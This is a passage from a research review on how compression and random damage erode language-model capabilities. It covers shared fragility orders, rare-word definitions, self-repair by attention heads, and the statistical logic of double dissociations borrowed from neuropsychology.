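To find out whether the kind of damage determines what a model loses, Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, damaged eight instruction-tuned models in seven ways. The models have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the treatments were random:

- adding noise to the weights
- setting weights to zero
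- silencing MLP units
- removing whole layers

The other three were the compression methods Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. Low-rank compression was not among the seven.

Each model attempted 16 tasks, including adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities, copying a nonsense word and answering questions from public benchmarks. Every task came in four answer formats, in which the model chose among candidate answers, wrote the bare answer, wrote it inside a small piece of JSON, or wrote it twice.

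Guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so Wang and Bagci measured how much of a task's above-chance accuracy survived. If accuracy falls from 65% to 45% on such questions, the model keeps half of it (20 of the original 40 points above chance). They then modelled the surviving share $c$ as

$$c = \exp(-n\,h)$$

Here $h$ is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and $n$ is the fragility of one task in one format. If one task has $n = 0.5$ and another has $n = 2$, they keep 78% and 37% of their above-chance accuracy at $h = 0.5$, and 61% and 14% at $h = 1$. Stronger damage lowers both scores, but the more fragile task always loses the larger share.

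Fitted separately to each model and kind of damage, the formula explained 70% to 95% of the variation in losses. Different kinds of damage largely give the same tasks a high $n$. The median correlation in task fragility was 0.90 between two kinds of random damage to the same model, and 0.875 between a compression method and random damage to the same model. A few extreme tasks don't account for all of this agreement, since the correlation with compression was still 0.73 without the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one.

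The agreement was strongest in the smallest model. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between random damages was 0.96 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.91 at 7 billion, 0.76 at 14 billion and 0.84 at 32 billion.

In every model, recall of capital cities was among the last abilities to fail, while the MLP damage, the noise and the pruning all made the models fail MMLU knowledge questions relatively early. A researcher who tried only one of these treatments could easily have attributed this difference to the particular weights it damaged.

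### What makes a task or a fact fragile

Tasks with smaller average margins in the intact model failed earlier (rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.73). In six of seven models, the margin predicted fragility better than the intact model's accuracy did, so task difficulty doesn't fully explain which tasks failed first.

Wang and Bagci connect this to their formula. Suppose survival depends only on the ratio of a task's typical margin $\mu$ to the size $\sigma$ of the disturbance. The formula separates the loss into a task term and a damage term, and a function of $\mu/\sigma$ can be split that way only if it is a power law. This gives

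$$n \propto \mu^{-\beta}$$

With $\beta = 2$, a task with half the margin is four times as fragile. The median estimate of $\beta$ was 1.95, but estimates for single models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07. The margin account usually assumes normally distributed shifts, which don't produce an exact power law either. The formula is probably best treated as a good approximation over the range of damage tested.

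Answers that appear more often in training text also tended to last longer under compression. Wang and Bagci counted how often each answer appears in Dolma, an open collection of such text. The median correlation between this count and survival was 0.42 for capital cities, 0.38 for science questions, and 0.08 for codes that the model only had to look up in the prompt.

In the capital-city data, a common capital name protected a fact even after controlling for how common the country's name was, but a common country name gave no clear protection. An earlier study by Wu and colleagues seemed to show the opposite, that compression spares knowledge about obscure things, but it grouped questions by the popularity of the thing asked about, which in the capital-city questions is the country.

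The answer format mattered at least as much as the task. Under random damage, writing a bare answer was typically 1.5 times as fragile as choosing one, writing it in JSON was 2.5 times as fragile, and writing it twice was 8 times as fragile. When a damaged model failed to write an answer twice, it could still give the right bare answer in 69% of cases.

Fragility under random damage also predicted which individual facts compression would remove. For each fact, Wang and Bagci calculated the share of randomly damaged copies that still answered correctly. This share's median correlation with survival was 0.69 under Wanda, 0.71 under SparseGPT and 0.58 under GPTQ. Survival correlated less with the frequency of the answer (0.23 to 0.37) and with the item's margin in the intact model (0.09 to 0.13).

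The weak margin result probably reflects a mismatch between measures rather than a problem with the margin account. Wang and Bagci measured the margin among a few candidates, then tested whether the model could *write* the answer. To write "Canberra", a model must rank the right token above every other token at each step, and its lead over "Sydney" and two other cities is weak evidence that it will do so. When the damaged models chose among candidates instead, the margin's correlation with survival rose to between 0.55 and 0.66. Deng's main experiments compare two candidate words both before and after compression, so the margin should be informative there.

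### Where the shared order breaks down

Single items follow the order much less closely than whole tasks. The correlation in item survival between two kinds of random damage was only 0.17 to 0.33, depending on the model. But two runs of the *same* kind of damage, with different random choices, agreed almost as poorly, so most of the disagreement came from chance rather than the kind of damage. Wang and Bagci found higher correlations for single facts, probably because they pooled many damaged copies, which averages out much of the randomness.

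The lists of failed items from late and middle cuts would differ a great deal even if depth had no effect. A researcher can repeat random damage to see how much the lists vary, but truncating a given matrix to a given rank always produces the same result. For truncation, a researcher could get a rough idea of the variation by shifting the range of layers by one or two, or by dropping randomly chosen components.

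Wang and Bagci found that different models lost tasks in a similar order under either pruning method (median correlation above 0.92), but not under GPTQ (0.095). This is hard to reconcile with their results for random damage. Within each model, GPTQ broke tasks in much the same order as random damage did (correlations of 0.53 to 0.90), and the order under random damage was also similar across models. Noise may explain part of the discrepancy, since only six pairs of models could be tested and GPTQ was run at just three or four settings per model.

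Tasks with long answers didn't follow the order reliably either. Wang and Bagci tested worked mathematics, code, instruction following and function calling in four models under noise and under Wanda pruning. They predicted that at least 12 of the 16 combinations of task and model would keep roughly the same position under both treatments, but only 10 did. Mathematics became more fragile under pruning in three of the four models.

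The exception most relevant to localisation came from a control experiment that removed consecutive layers just before the last one. The table shows how closely task fragility under this removal correlates with task fragility under random noise, with the typical agreement among random damages for comparison.

| Model | Late-layer removal and noise | Random damages with one another |
|---|---|---|
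| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.04 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 0.86 |

Late damage broke tasks in a noticeably different order in all three models. Removing layers at random positions had kept to the shared order, so position seems a more likely cause than removal itself. (The late layers were also next to one another, which may matter.)

The evidence is thin, though. Wang and Bagci had planned to test at least five models, but only three had enough measurable tasks, so they count the prediction as not met. Qwen2.5-7B also departed from the shared order under random 2-bit quantisation, while the other models mostly followed it, so Qwen2.5-7B may just be unusual. Still, the study that makes the best case for general fragility found its clearest hint of a location effect in the late layers, as Deng's hypothesis predicts.

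### Rare words that a model can write but not define

Compression can harm one ability more than another even when nobody targets a particular layer. Singh and colleagues tested 27 small and mid-sized models on 429 rare English words. In one test, the model had to use the word while writing three sentences on a given topic. In the other, it had to define the word in one sentence. A program checked the definitions against a list of synonyms, and two language models also graded every definition to check the program's results.

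The table compares 16-bit models with copies compressed to about 2.6 bits per weight. "Word used" means only that the word appeared, not that the model used it correctly.

| Model | Word used, 16 bits (%) | Word used, 2.6 bits (%) | Defined correctly, 16 bits (%) | Defined correctly, 2.6 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 91 | 89 | 84 | 48 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 97 | 93 | 72 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89 | 58 | 82 | 32 |
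| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78 | 53 | 87 | 29 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 94 | 59 | 91 | 52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96 | 92 | 89 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95 | 91 | 90 | 87 |

Every model below 2 billion parameters lost a larger share of its definitions than of its ability to include the word. Most larger models lost little of either. Phi-4-mini lost a lot of both, with no reliable difference between the two losses.

Including a word is much easier, because the prompt supplies the word. If a model starts close to 100% on this easier task, the same underlying damage may barely lower that score but greatly lower the score on the harder task. Whether the two losses count as different can then depend on the scale used to compare them.

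Singh and colleagues therefore also compared definitions with one another by repeating the definition test with 100 common words. Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 43.6% of its rare definitions but only 12.0% of its common ones. LFM2-700M lost 41.8% of its rare definitions and showed no overall loss of common ones. The difference was statistically reliable in six of the eight models below 2 billion parameters. Within the rare set, losses were also greatest for the rarest words. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 80% of its definitions in the rarest third and 53% in the least rare third.

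These controls show that the definition task isn't simply too hard for a compressed model, but they don't show that definitions are stored in a particular part of the model. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that rare words probably have smaller margins, but they didn't record the probabilities needed to check. Their results fit Wang and Bagci's account well. Of the 16 tasks Wang and Bagci tested, copying a word had one of the larger margins in the intact models, and facts with rare answers were the first to fail.

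Singh and colleagues also suggest that location may matter. The file format they tested keeps the input embeddings and the output matrix at higher precision than the layers between them. Including a given word may rely mainly on these protected parts, while defining a word needs the interior layers. But they didn't inspect the weights, and protecting those matrices can't easily explain the gap between definitions of rare and common words, since both pass through the same interior layers.

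The size of the gap also depends on the compressed file. Two providers' versions of Llama-3.2-1B lost 61.1% and 43.6% of their definitions at the same nominal precision. Only 63 of the 429 definitions were identical between the two providers' 16-bit files, so some of the difference existed before compression.

In Qwen2.5-3B, a model size that Deng also tested, the pattern changed with the degree of compression. At about 3 bits, the model included the word in 83% of its three-sentence answers, down from 92%, while correct definitions fell from 89% to 47%. At 2.6 bits, it could do neither task, so testing only at that setting would have shown no dissociation.

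### How other components offset damage

A model can also keep giving the right answer because other parts of the network change what they contribute, which researchers call self-repair. Gupta and colleagues measured it in a task where the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the margin is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

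Some attention heads, called retrieval heads, find "Mary" in the sentence and raise the score of her name. Others, called copy-suppression heads, respond to the name the model is about to predict and lower its score. If the retrieval heads weaken, the copy-suppression heads have less to respond to and lower the score less.

Gupta and colleagues damaged the retrieval heads and accounted for the change in the margin with the identity

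$$H = D - R - B - N$$

- $H$, the harm, is how far the final margin falls.
- $D$, the deficit, is how much less the damaged heads contribute directly to the margin.
- $R$, the release, is how much less the suppression heads subtract.
- $B$, the backup, is the net change in what all other heads and MLPs contribute.
- $N$ is the change due to the final normalisation step.

The equation holds by definition, because $N$ covers whatever the other terms leave out. It is useful because it shows how large each term is. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, the network compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss. Release accounted for 0.32 of this, backup for 0.51 and normalisation for 0.14.

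The network also compensated for damage from quantisation. Rounding ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits lowered their direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the final margin fell by only 0.54 because the rest of the network offset about two thirds of the loss. This test used deliberately poor rounding steps, so the figures don't describe an ordinary 4-bit model. With better steps and a smaller deficit, the rest of the same model offset 45% of the deficit.

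The next table shows what happened in six Pythia models after Gupta and colleagues removed or weakened retrieval heads to cause a similar deficit in each. A negative harm means the margin was larger than in the intact model. All figures are in logits.

| Pythia model | Deficit ($D$) | Release ($R$) | Backup ($B$) | Normalisation ($N$) | Harm ($H$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
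| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smallest models fully repaired the damage, while the three largest left more than half of it unrepaired. Gupta and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker suppression in larger models, which leaves less to release. That explanation fits the 410-million-parameter model, but it can't explain the change between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, where release went up and backup collapsed.

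Components may respond to damage even when the net backup is small. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, Gupta and colleagues held the outputs of the heads that normally compensate at their original values, and the harm rose from 0.48 to 1.32 logits. Those heads had been compensating for much of the damage, and changes elsewhere may have cancelled much of what they added. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from attention heads. Damage to that head could make the model much less tolerant of damage elsewhere, even if the head had no important role in the undamaged model.

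Larger models can repair less damage and still lose fewer definitions under ordinary quantisation, as Singh and colleagues found they do, because the same bit width may do less internal damage to a larger model. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately made the internal damage roughly equal. Even after they rounded 170 retrieval heads in the 2.8-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, the deficit stayed below half a logit.

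Repair also depends on how much of the network remains intact. When Gupta and colleagues removed a random half of the attention heads, average repair was close to zero, since this removes many of the heads that might have compensated. In their quantisation experiments, they rounded only the retrieval heads and left the suppression heads unchanged, so the results don't show how much repair remains when every layer is compressed. The results also come from one task with templated sentences.

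### Overshoot towards the right answer

The four smaller Pythia models overshoot towards the right answer, which is the reverse of a wrong-dip. When measured with the logit lens, the average lead of "Mary" over "John" rises above its final value in the intermediate layers and then shrinks.

Suppose the correct answer leads by 6 logits in a middle layer and by 4 at the output. Deng's formula would give this trajectory a wrong-dip of zero, because the correct answer never falls behind. Damaging the late layers that reduce this lead would make the answer more secure. Late layers can therefore change an answer's score considerably without reversing an earlier preference for the wrong answer.

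Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression develops during training to correct the overshoot. Suppression and overshoot broadly rise and fall together across copies saved at different stages of training, which fits this idea but doesn't establish it.

The overshoot also depends on what "Mary" is compared with. When Gupta and colleagues compared "Mary" with the average of all other tokens, the lead was largest at the final layer in all six models. The lead over "John" must therefore shrink because "John" gains more than "Mary" in the late layers, which is hard to explain by suppression of the right name alone. A wrong-dip also compares two chosen words, so it may reflect late changes to either of them.

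### Which of Deng's results each explanation covers

The table compares the two explanations with Deng's main findings. "High-dip" items are those with a large wrong-dip in the intact model.

| Finding | Fragile items | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| High-dip items fail more under late low-rank cuts | Yes, if they have small margins | Only in part |
| High-dip items fail more under middle pruning | Yes, if they have small margins | Yes, if late layers can repair only the other items |
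| Middle low-rank cuts show no clear link with the dip on the main set | Not easily | Yes |
| 3-bit rounding breaks many items regardless of dip | No | Not clearly |
| Silencing the last 15% of blocks barely lowers accuracy | Yes, if few items have small margins | No |
| Models fail to write the right letter but still prefer the right phrase | Yes, through the answer format | No |

General fragility explains why several kinds of structural damage, at different depths, broke the same sort of item. It explains the quantisation results less well, because if high-dip items were simply the easiest to break, coarse rounding should have broken them first. Wang and Bagci's results strengthen this objection, because GPTQ removed many of the same facts as random damage did.

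Random variation between runs is unlikely to have hidden such a link, since Deng found none in four models that each lost over a hundred items. But guessing by such badly damaged models might have hidden it.

The rarity of an answer is a poor explanation for the results on the matched pairs. Each candidate word is right for one text and wrong for the other, so a general advantage for the more common word would help on one text and hurt on the other. Pairs of two rare words could still be more fragile than the rest.

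Compensation is most useful for explaining the middle cuts. A middle cut may have damaged high-dip items more than others, and the intact late layers may then have repaired enough of them to hide the difference. Compensation could also explain why the model that Deng fine-tuned only in its last quarter withstood a middle cut so well. Its retrained late layers may have learned to make up for poor input, though wider margins would have the same effect.

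Compensation can't explain why silencing the last blocks did so little harm. There was no later layer to make up for the loss, and the final normalisation rescales the margin without changing which of the two words scores higher. Those blocks must have added little to most margins, or their contributions must have largely cancelled out.

Two further experiments would help separate these explanations from late rescue. To measure general fragility, a researcher could add random noise to many copies of the intact model and record how often each matched pair survives. If the wrong-dip still predicted failures under the late cut among pairs with similar survival rates, fragility alone would not explain those failures. To measure compensation, the researcher could make the middle cut and hold the late layers' outputs at their original values, as Gupta and colleagues did with single heads. If high-dip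 items then failed much more often than others, repair had been masking their dependence on the middle layers.

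## What a dissociation shows about a localised mechanism

Deng calls the contrast between low-rank compression and the other treatments a double dissociation. The term comes from neuropsychology, where researchers use the effects of brain injuries to work out how healthy minds are organised. They have argued for decades about what a double dissociation proves, and most of their arguments also apply to damaged language models.

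### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another. The two tasks may depend on different parts of the system, or the impaired task may make heavier demands on the same part. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who can't run but can walk normally, even though walking also uses the knee.

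A double dissociation adds a case with the reverse pattern. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes a famous pair of patients. HM had lost parts of both temporal lobes in surgery, and a head injury had damaged KF's left parietal lobe.

| Patient | Repeating digits (short-term memory) | Learning new material (long-term memory) |
|---|---|---|
| HM | Normal: six digits forwards, five backwards | Impaired |
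| KF | Impaired: recalled only the first of two digits | Normal |

In the 1960s, the leading model held that information could enter long-term memory only through short-term memory. Long-term learning would therefore need everything that short-term memory needs, and more. HM fitted this model, but KF did not. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he said such a patient was theoretically impossible. The case moved researchers towards models with a separate route into long-term memory.

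Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. His definition also required the two patients to have injuries in different parts of the brain. Later researchers dropped this condition because they wanted to identify components of the mind, wherever those were. Tracing a capability loss to particular layers requires Teuber's stricter definition.

Teuber thought a double dissociation was necessary for conclusive proof that a function was specific to one area. Davies argues, more modestly, that a double dissociation makes it harder to explain the results by saying that one task is more difficult, so it shifts support from some theories to others but never proves that two separate components exist. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, adds that theories based on patients largely agree with theories based on healthy people, which would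 be a strange coincidence if the patients' dissociations were mostly artefacts.

The inference is in some ways safer for language models than for patients. With patients, it requires assuming that everyone's mind had the same components before injury, and that injury doesn't create new ones. Compressed copies of one model start with identical weights, and the experimenter chooses where to damage them. The untouched weights stay the same, although their outputs can change and offset some of the damage.

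### One system at two levels of damage

A single system can seem to produce a double dissociation if one patient has more severe damage than the other. Davies explains this problem, drawing on Shallice's 1988 book, *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. The scores below are invented.

| Damage | Score on task I (%) | Score on task II (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Mild (patient A) | 95 | 70 |
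| Severe (patient B) | 20 | 40 |

Patient A may do better on task I than on task II, and patient B the reverse, even if both tasks depend on the same system. This could happen if task I withstands mild damage and then collapses while task II declines steadily.

Shallice's remedy is to compare the patients on each task. A must do better than B on task I, and B must do better than A on task II. A single system can't produce this crossover if more damage never improves performance. The table has no crossover, because A does better than B on both tasks.

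Wang and Bagci's formula describes a single system of this kind, because it gives each kind of damage only one strength. When they fitted all seven kinds of damage together, giving each combination of task and answer format one fragility, the formula explained 72% to 82% of the variation in each model. Separate fits for each kind of damage explained 84% to 91%. One strength per kind of damage therefore accounts for most of the variation, but leaves some room for effects specific to one kind.

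Matching the total damage makes a crossover easy to recognise. Suppose an experimenter has 90 items with large wrong-dips and 90 with small ones, and two cuts that each break 12 items:

| Treatment (invented results) | High-dip items broken | Low-dip items broken |
|---|---|---|
| Late cut | 10 | 2 |
| Middle cut | 5 | 7 |
| Stronger quantisation | 20 | 18 |

The two cuts break the same number of items, so any difference in how their failures divide between the groups is a crossover. Even this lopsided result is only modest evidence (p ≈ 0.04 for a difference between the two odds ratios, treating the cuts as independent). Quantisation also spreads its failures almost evenly, but it breaks more items than the late cut in both groups. A single system could produce this difference between quantisation and the late cut if low-dip items withstand mild damage but fail quickly as the damage increases.

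*Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (Dunn and Kirsner, 1988) proposes a more general test called reversed association. It requires that both tasks improve between one pair of conditions, and that one task improves while the other gets worse between another pair. *Beyond Existence* (Kadlec and van Rooij, 2003) shows that this pattern rules out a single process if changes in the process always move each task's performance in a consistent direction.

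The pattern doesn't show that two processes are independent, though. In their counterexample, performance is the sum of two processes, $p_1 + p_2$, but the second depends on the first, with $p_2 = -p_1^2$. Performance is then $p_1 - p_1^2$, which rises until $p_1 = 0.5$ and falls after that. Self-repair in language models has a similar structure, because copy-suppression heads subtract more when retrieval heads contribute more. A crossover between two compressed models could therefore come from components that respond to each other.

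### Networks that dissociate without separate modules

In 1995, David Plaut analysed a neural network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* reports that damaging the network could produce a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, even though it had no separate components for the two.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network. They trained ten versions to turn the spelling of 80 short words into 113 features of meaning. Sixty of the words were concrete, such as "bed", and twenty were abstract, such as "loss". They then made ten copies of each network and removed 10% to 80% of the connections at random. In one experiment they removed connections from spelling to meaning, and in the other, connections among the units for meaning.

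Damage to the spelling-to-meaning connections usually harmed performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage, some copies did worse on concrete words. Two copies could therefore form a double dissociation even though both had lost connections of the same type. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) reports a similar result, in which the apparent double dissociations in a network were just the two tails of a bell curve.

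These results are a stronger argument against relying on single cases than against dissociations in general. Malharin and colleagues counted a network as an example if its error was larger for one kind of word, without testing whether the difference exceeded chance. When results were averaged over 100 networks, the location of the damage did matter. Removing connections among the meaning units harmed concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases.

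One late cut and one middle cut of a language model are also single cases, so an experimenter should repeat each cut over slightly shifted layers before attributing a difference between them to depth.

Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, explains that a shared system can also produce a double dissociation when the tasks differ only in some tiny component. For example, one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, even though people don't have separate digestive systems for the two foods.

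The tasks may also use the same parts and differ only in which parts have a backup. Healthy people use their right hand and their legs both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. A person with an injured right hand can't write on the blackboard but can pick fruit with the left hand. A person with injured legs can't pick fruit but can write while sitting down. In the same way, low-dip items might survive a late cut because the network has another route to their answers, even if the intact model uses its late layers as much for them as for high-dip items.

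Chater accepts that even a single dissociation can be informative if a whole class of theories can't reproduce it. Deng's quantisation results are useful in this way because they count against general fragility as the whole explanation.

### The missing comparison in Deng's results

Deng reports that high-dip items failed more often under late low-rank compression, but not clearly under middle low-rank compression or whole-model quantisation. In both contrasts the effect is clearer under late compression, so they are two single dissociations rather than a double dissociation.

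A double dissociation could still come from adding a second predictor. The table shows what Deng reports for the wrong-dip and the margin.

| Predictor | Failures under structural damage | Failures under quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-dip | Predicts them | Predicts them weakly or not at all |
| Margin | Not reported | Predicts them |

The margin would complete a double dissociation if it predicted quantisation failures better than structural ones. In Khan and Tiwari's encoder, it predicted both kinds of failure. If it also predicts both in Qwen and Llama, the margin is a general predictor of failure, and only the dip distinguishes the two kinds of damage.

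Teuber's version would require some items to fail more under middle damage than under late damage, and others to show the reverse. Deng doesn't identify any items that are especially vulnerable to middle damage. Whole-model quantisation can't replace the middle cut in this test because it damages every layer.

Deng's results come closest to a reversal on the short vignettes. Failures there tended to fall on high-dip items when Deng compared full phrases, and on low-dip items when the models had to choose a letter. The letter result has a rank-biserial correlation of 0.75, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means complete separation. But this contrast is between ways of answering, so it doesn't help locate either kind of failure in the network.

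### Comparing two p values

In the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the dip predicted failures significantly under the late cut (p = 0.0016) but not under the middle cut (p = 0.14). The difference between these two results might not itself be statistically significant.

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when a patient's score on one task is just below the normal range and the score on another is just inside it. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, therefore require the two scores to differ significantly from each other before they call the pattern a dissociation.

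A rough version of this test needs only the p values. A two-sided p of 0.0016 corresponds to an effect 3.16 standard errors from zero, and a p of 0.14 to one 1.48 standard errors from zero. If the two tests are independent, point in the same direction and have equal standard errors, then

$$z = \frac{3.16 - 1.48}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.19$$

which gives p ≈ 0.23. The next table applies the same calculation to Deng's other comparisons, using the late cut to rank 128 for the base 0.5-billion-parameter model and to rank 64 for the others.

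| Qwen2.5 model | Late cut compared with | p, late cut | p, other treatment | p, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, base | Middle cut | 0.0016 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 0.5B, instruction-tuned | Middle cut | 0.031 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 3B, base | Middle cut | 0.035 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.5B, base | 8-bit quantisation | 0.0016 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 0.5B, instruction-tuned | 8-bit quantisation | 0.031 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

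None of the three depth comparisons comes close to significance. The published p values therefore don't establish a difference between the effects of late and middle cuts, though one may still exist.

The assumptions matter a lot. Deng doesn't report the direction of the middle-cut results. If the failed items had smaller dips than the survivors under the middle cut of the 0.5-billion-parameter base model, the difference would be significant (p ≈ 0.001). Both cuts also used the same items, so the two results are probably correlated, which makes a difference easier to detect. The 0.23 in the first row would fall to 0.05 if the correlation were about 0.63. Deng could settle the question by testing the difference directly on the item-level results.

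The comparison with 8-bit quantisation looks better for the base model. But equal standard errors are least plausible for that comparison, because 8-bit quantisation probably broke very few items.

### Too few failures to detect a link

If the dip is unrelated to failure, its AUROC for telling failed items from survivors varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N+1}{12\,f\,(N-f)}}$$

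where $N$ is the number of items and $f$ the number of failures. The table applies this to Deng's 278 pairs. The numbers of failures are hypothetical, and the chances in the last column are approximate.

| Failures | AUROC needed for p < 0.05 | Chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.68 | 57% |
| 30 | 0.61 | 95% |

With only three failures, a test would usually miss a fairly strong link. Suppose the late cut broke ten items and the dip predicted them with p = 0.0016, which implies an AUROC of about 0.79. If 8-bit quantisation broke three items and the dip predicted them with the same AUROC, the p value would be about 0.08. The dip would then seem to predict one kind of failure and not the other, although the link was equally strong in both.

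Deng's p values for 8-bit quantisation are much higher than 0.08, so the observed link was probably weaker than a p value of 0.08 would suggest. They still leave the strength of the link very uncertain. If the p value of 0.78 came from three failures, the AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

### Dose and guessing

Teuber thought that a brain injury might have two effects, "a specific one, depending on locus, and a general one, perhaps depending on size". The same distinction applies to compression, so an experimenter has to hold the general effect constant before attributing any loss of capability to where the model was compressed.

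Deng's 3-bit experiments with one scale per channel caused many failures, but they damaged the models much more than the late cut did. The four models with 7 and 8 billion parameters kept at least 94% accuracy after the late cut, but only 45% to 59% after 3-bit rounding.

Those lower figures may be close to chance, depending on how Deng scored the pairs. If a pair counts as correct when the final DiD has the right sign, random guessing would get half of them right on average, and with 278 pairs it would score between 44% and 56% about 95% of the time. Three of the four models fall within that range, and the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, at 59%, is slightly above it.

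If a pair counts as correct only when the model answers both texts correctly, independent guesses would succeed on 25% of pairs, and all four models score far above that. Deng treats the final DiD as the model's decision, which suggests that chance is 50%, but doesn't specify the scoring rule for these runs.

Guessing can hide a real link between dip and failure. Suppose chance is 50%, and a model scoring 59% still knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Then

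$$0.59 = k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

and $k$ is 18%. The model guesses on the other 82% and gets half of those right, so 41 of its 59 percentage points of accuracy come from luck. Now suppose the dip separates lost answers from retained ones with an AUROC of 0.7. The failures are all lost answers, but most of the apparent survivors are too, and the dip can't separate unlucky guesses from lucky ones. The observed AUROC is therefore only

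$$\frac{0.18 \times 0.7 + 0.41 \times 0.5}{0.59} \approx 0.56$$

This corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.10, but with 278 pairs a correlation must reach about 0.12 to be significant. Deng's correlations of about zero in these four models are therefore compatible with a moderate link. No predictor can work in a model that has lost the capability entirely and guesses on every item.

The margin would be a useful check. If it predicted failures in these same runs, the models couldn't just be guessing, and it would be more informative that the dip doesn't predict those failures.

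The 3-bit runs with finer scales largely avoid both problems, because the models stayed well above chance under either scoring rule and still failed about 30 or more items. If Deng's weak correlations between dip and failure come mainly from these runs, they are the best evidence that the dip predicts quantisation failures poorly. The comparison would be fair if a late cut caused about as many failures in the same models, but Deng's late cuts broke far fewer of these items.

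### Prediction, causal need, specificity and storage

The statement that late layers rescue certain items can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the dip *predicts* which items will fail when late layers are damaged. This could be true even if the dip has no role in the failures and tends to be larger on items with small margins. This claim is the best-supported of Deng's, with evidence from several treatments and two model families.

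A stronger claim is that high-dip items *depend* on the late layers. Deng's attenuation experiment supports this, because weakening only the late blocks' contributions made the model fail some high-dip items. But those items might depend just as much on the middle layers.

An old experiment on rats, which Davies takes from the psychologist Karl Lashley, shows why that matters. Injury to one area of the cortex abolished both the rats' ability to distinguish levels of brightness and their memory of a maze. Injury to any other area of equal size also abolished their memory of the maze, but not their ability to distinguish brightness. An experimenter who damaged only the first area would have correctly concluded that both abilities needed it, but would have had to damage other areas to learn that only the ability to distinguish brightness was *specific* to it.

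Davies separates two questions about specificity. Here, the first is whether high-dip items depend on late layers more than on other layers, and the second is whether late layers matter more to high-dip items than to other items. The attenuation experiment shows that the answer to the second is yes, since low-dip items hardly flipped. It can't answer the first without a middle-layer control.

The strongest claim is that the late weights *store* what decides the answer. Damage experiments are a poor guide to storage, as Deng's training results illustrate. Deng fine-tuned only the last quarter of a Qwen2.5-7B model, so the model must have stored everything it learned from fine-tuning there, yet it withstood damage to the middle layers unusually well. A researcher who saw only that result might have concluded that training had strengthened the middle layers.

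### A design that would test specificity

An experimenter could divide Qwen2.5-3B's 36 layers into six windows of six and cut the same MLP matrices in one window at a time. Testing every window would avoid choosing one region to represent "the middle", and would show whether any effect rises gradually with depth or appears only near the output.

The rank should be set for each window so that every cut breaks the same share of a separate set of similar items and moves about the same amount of probability. This kind of calibration works reasonably well. Wang and Bagci estimated the strength of each compression from four tasks, then combined it with each task's fragility under random damage to predict accuracy on twelve other tasks. The median error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 when they assumed that all tasks declined equally. Two runs of the same random damage differed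 by about 12 points, so calibration will never match the windows exactly, and each window needs several slightly different cuts.

For each item $i$ and window $w$, the experimenter would then fit

$$\log\frac{P(\text{fail}_{iw})}{1-P(\text{fail}_{iw})} = a_w + b_w\,\text{margin}_i + c_w\,\text{dip}_i$$

$a_w$ accounts for any remaining difference in overall damage, and $b_w$ measures how much a larger margin protects an item. The important coefficient is $c_w$, the effect of the dip among items with equal margins. If late rescue occurs, $c_w$ should be larger in the late windows than in the middle ones.

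The test has to compare those coefficients directly. This makes it an interaction test, which checks whether the effect of the dip depends on the window. Every item goes through every cut, so the calculation should keep each item's results together. One way is to swap each item's late and middle results at random and refit the model, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the difference in $c_w$ is at least as large as the observed difference.

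Deng's 278 pairs are probably too few to detect a difference in the dip's AUROC between late and middle cuts. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.75 for late cuts and 0.60 for middle cuts, and each cut breaks 30 items. If we treat the cuts as independent, the experiment has only about an even chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require roughly 600 pairs, with about 64 failures at each depth.

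As a control, the experimenter could drop many random selections of components in each window, again matched for damage at the output. If the dip predicted failures in the late window under ordinary truncation but not under random dropping, the particular components that truncation drops would explain the result better than depth would.

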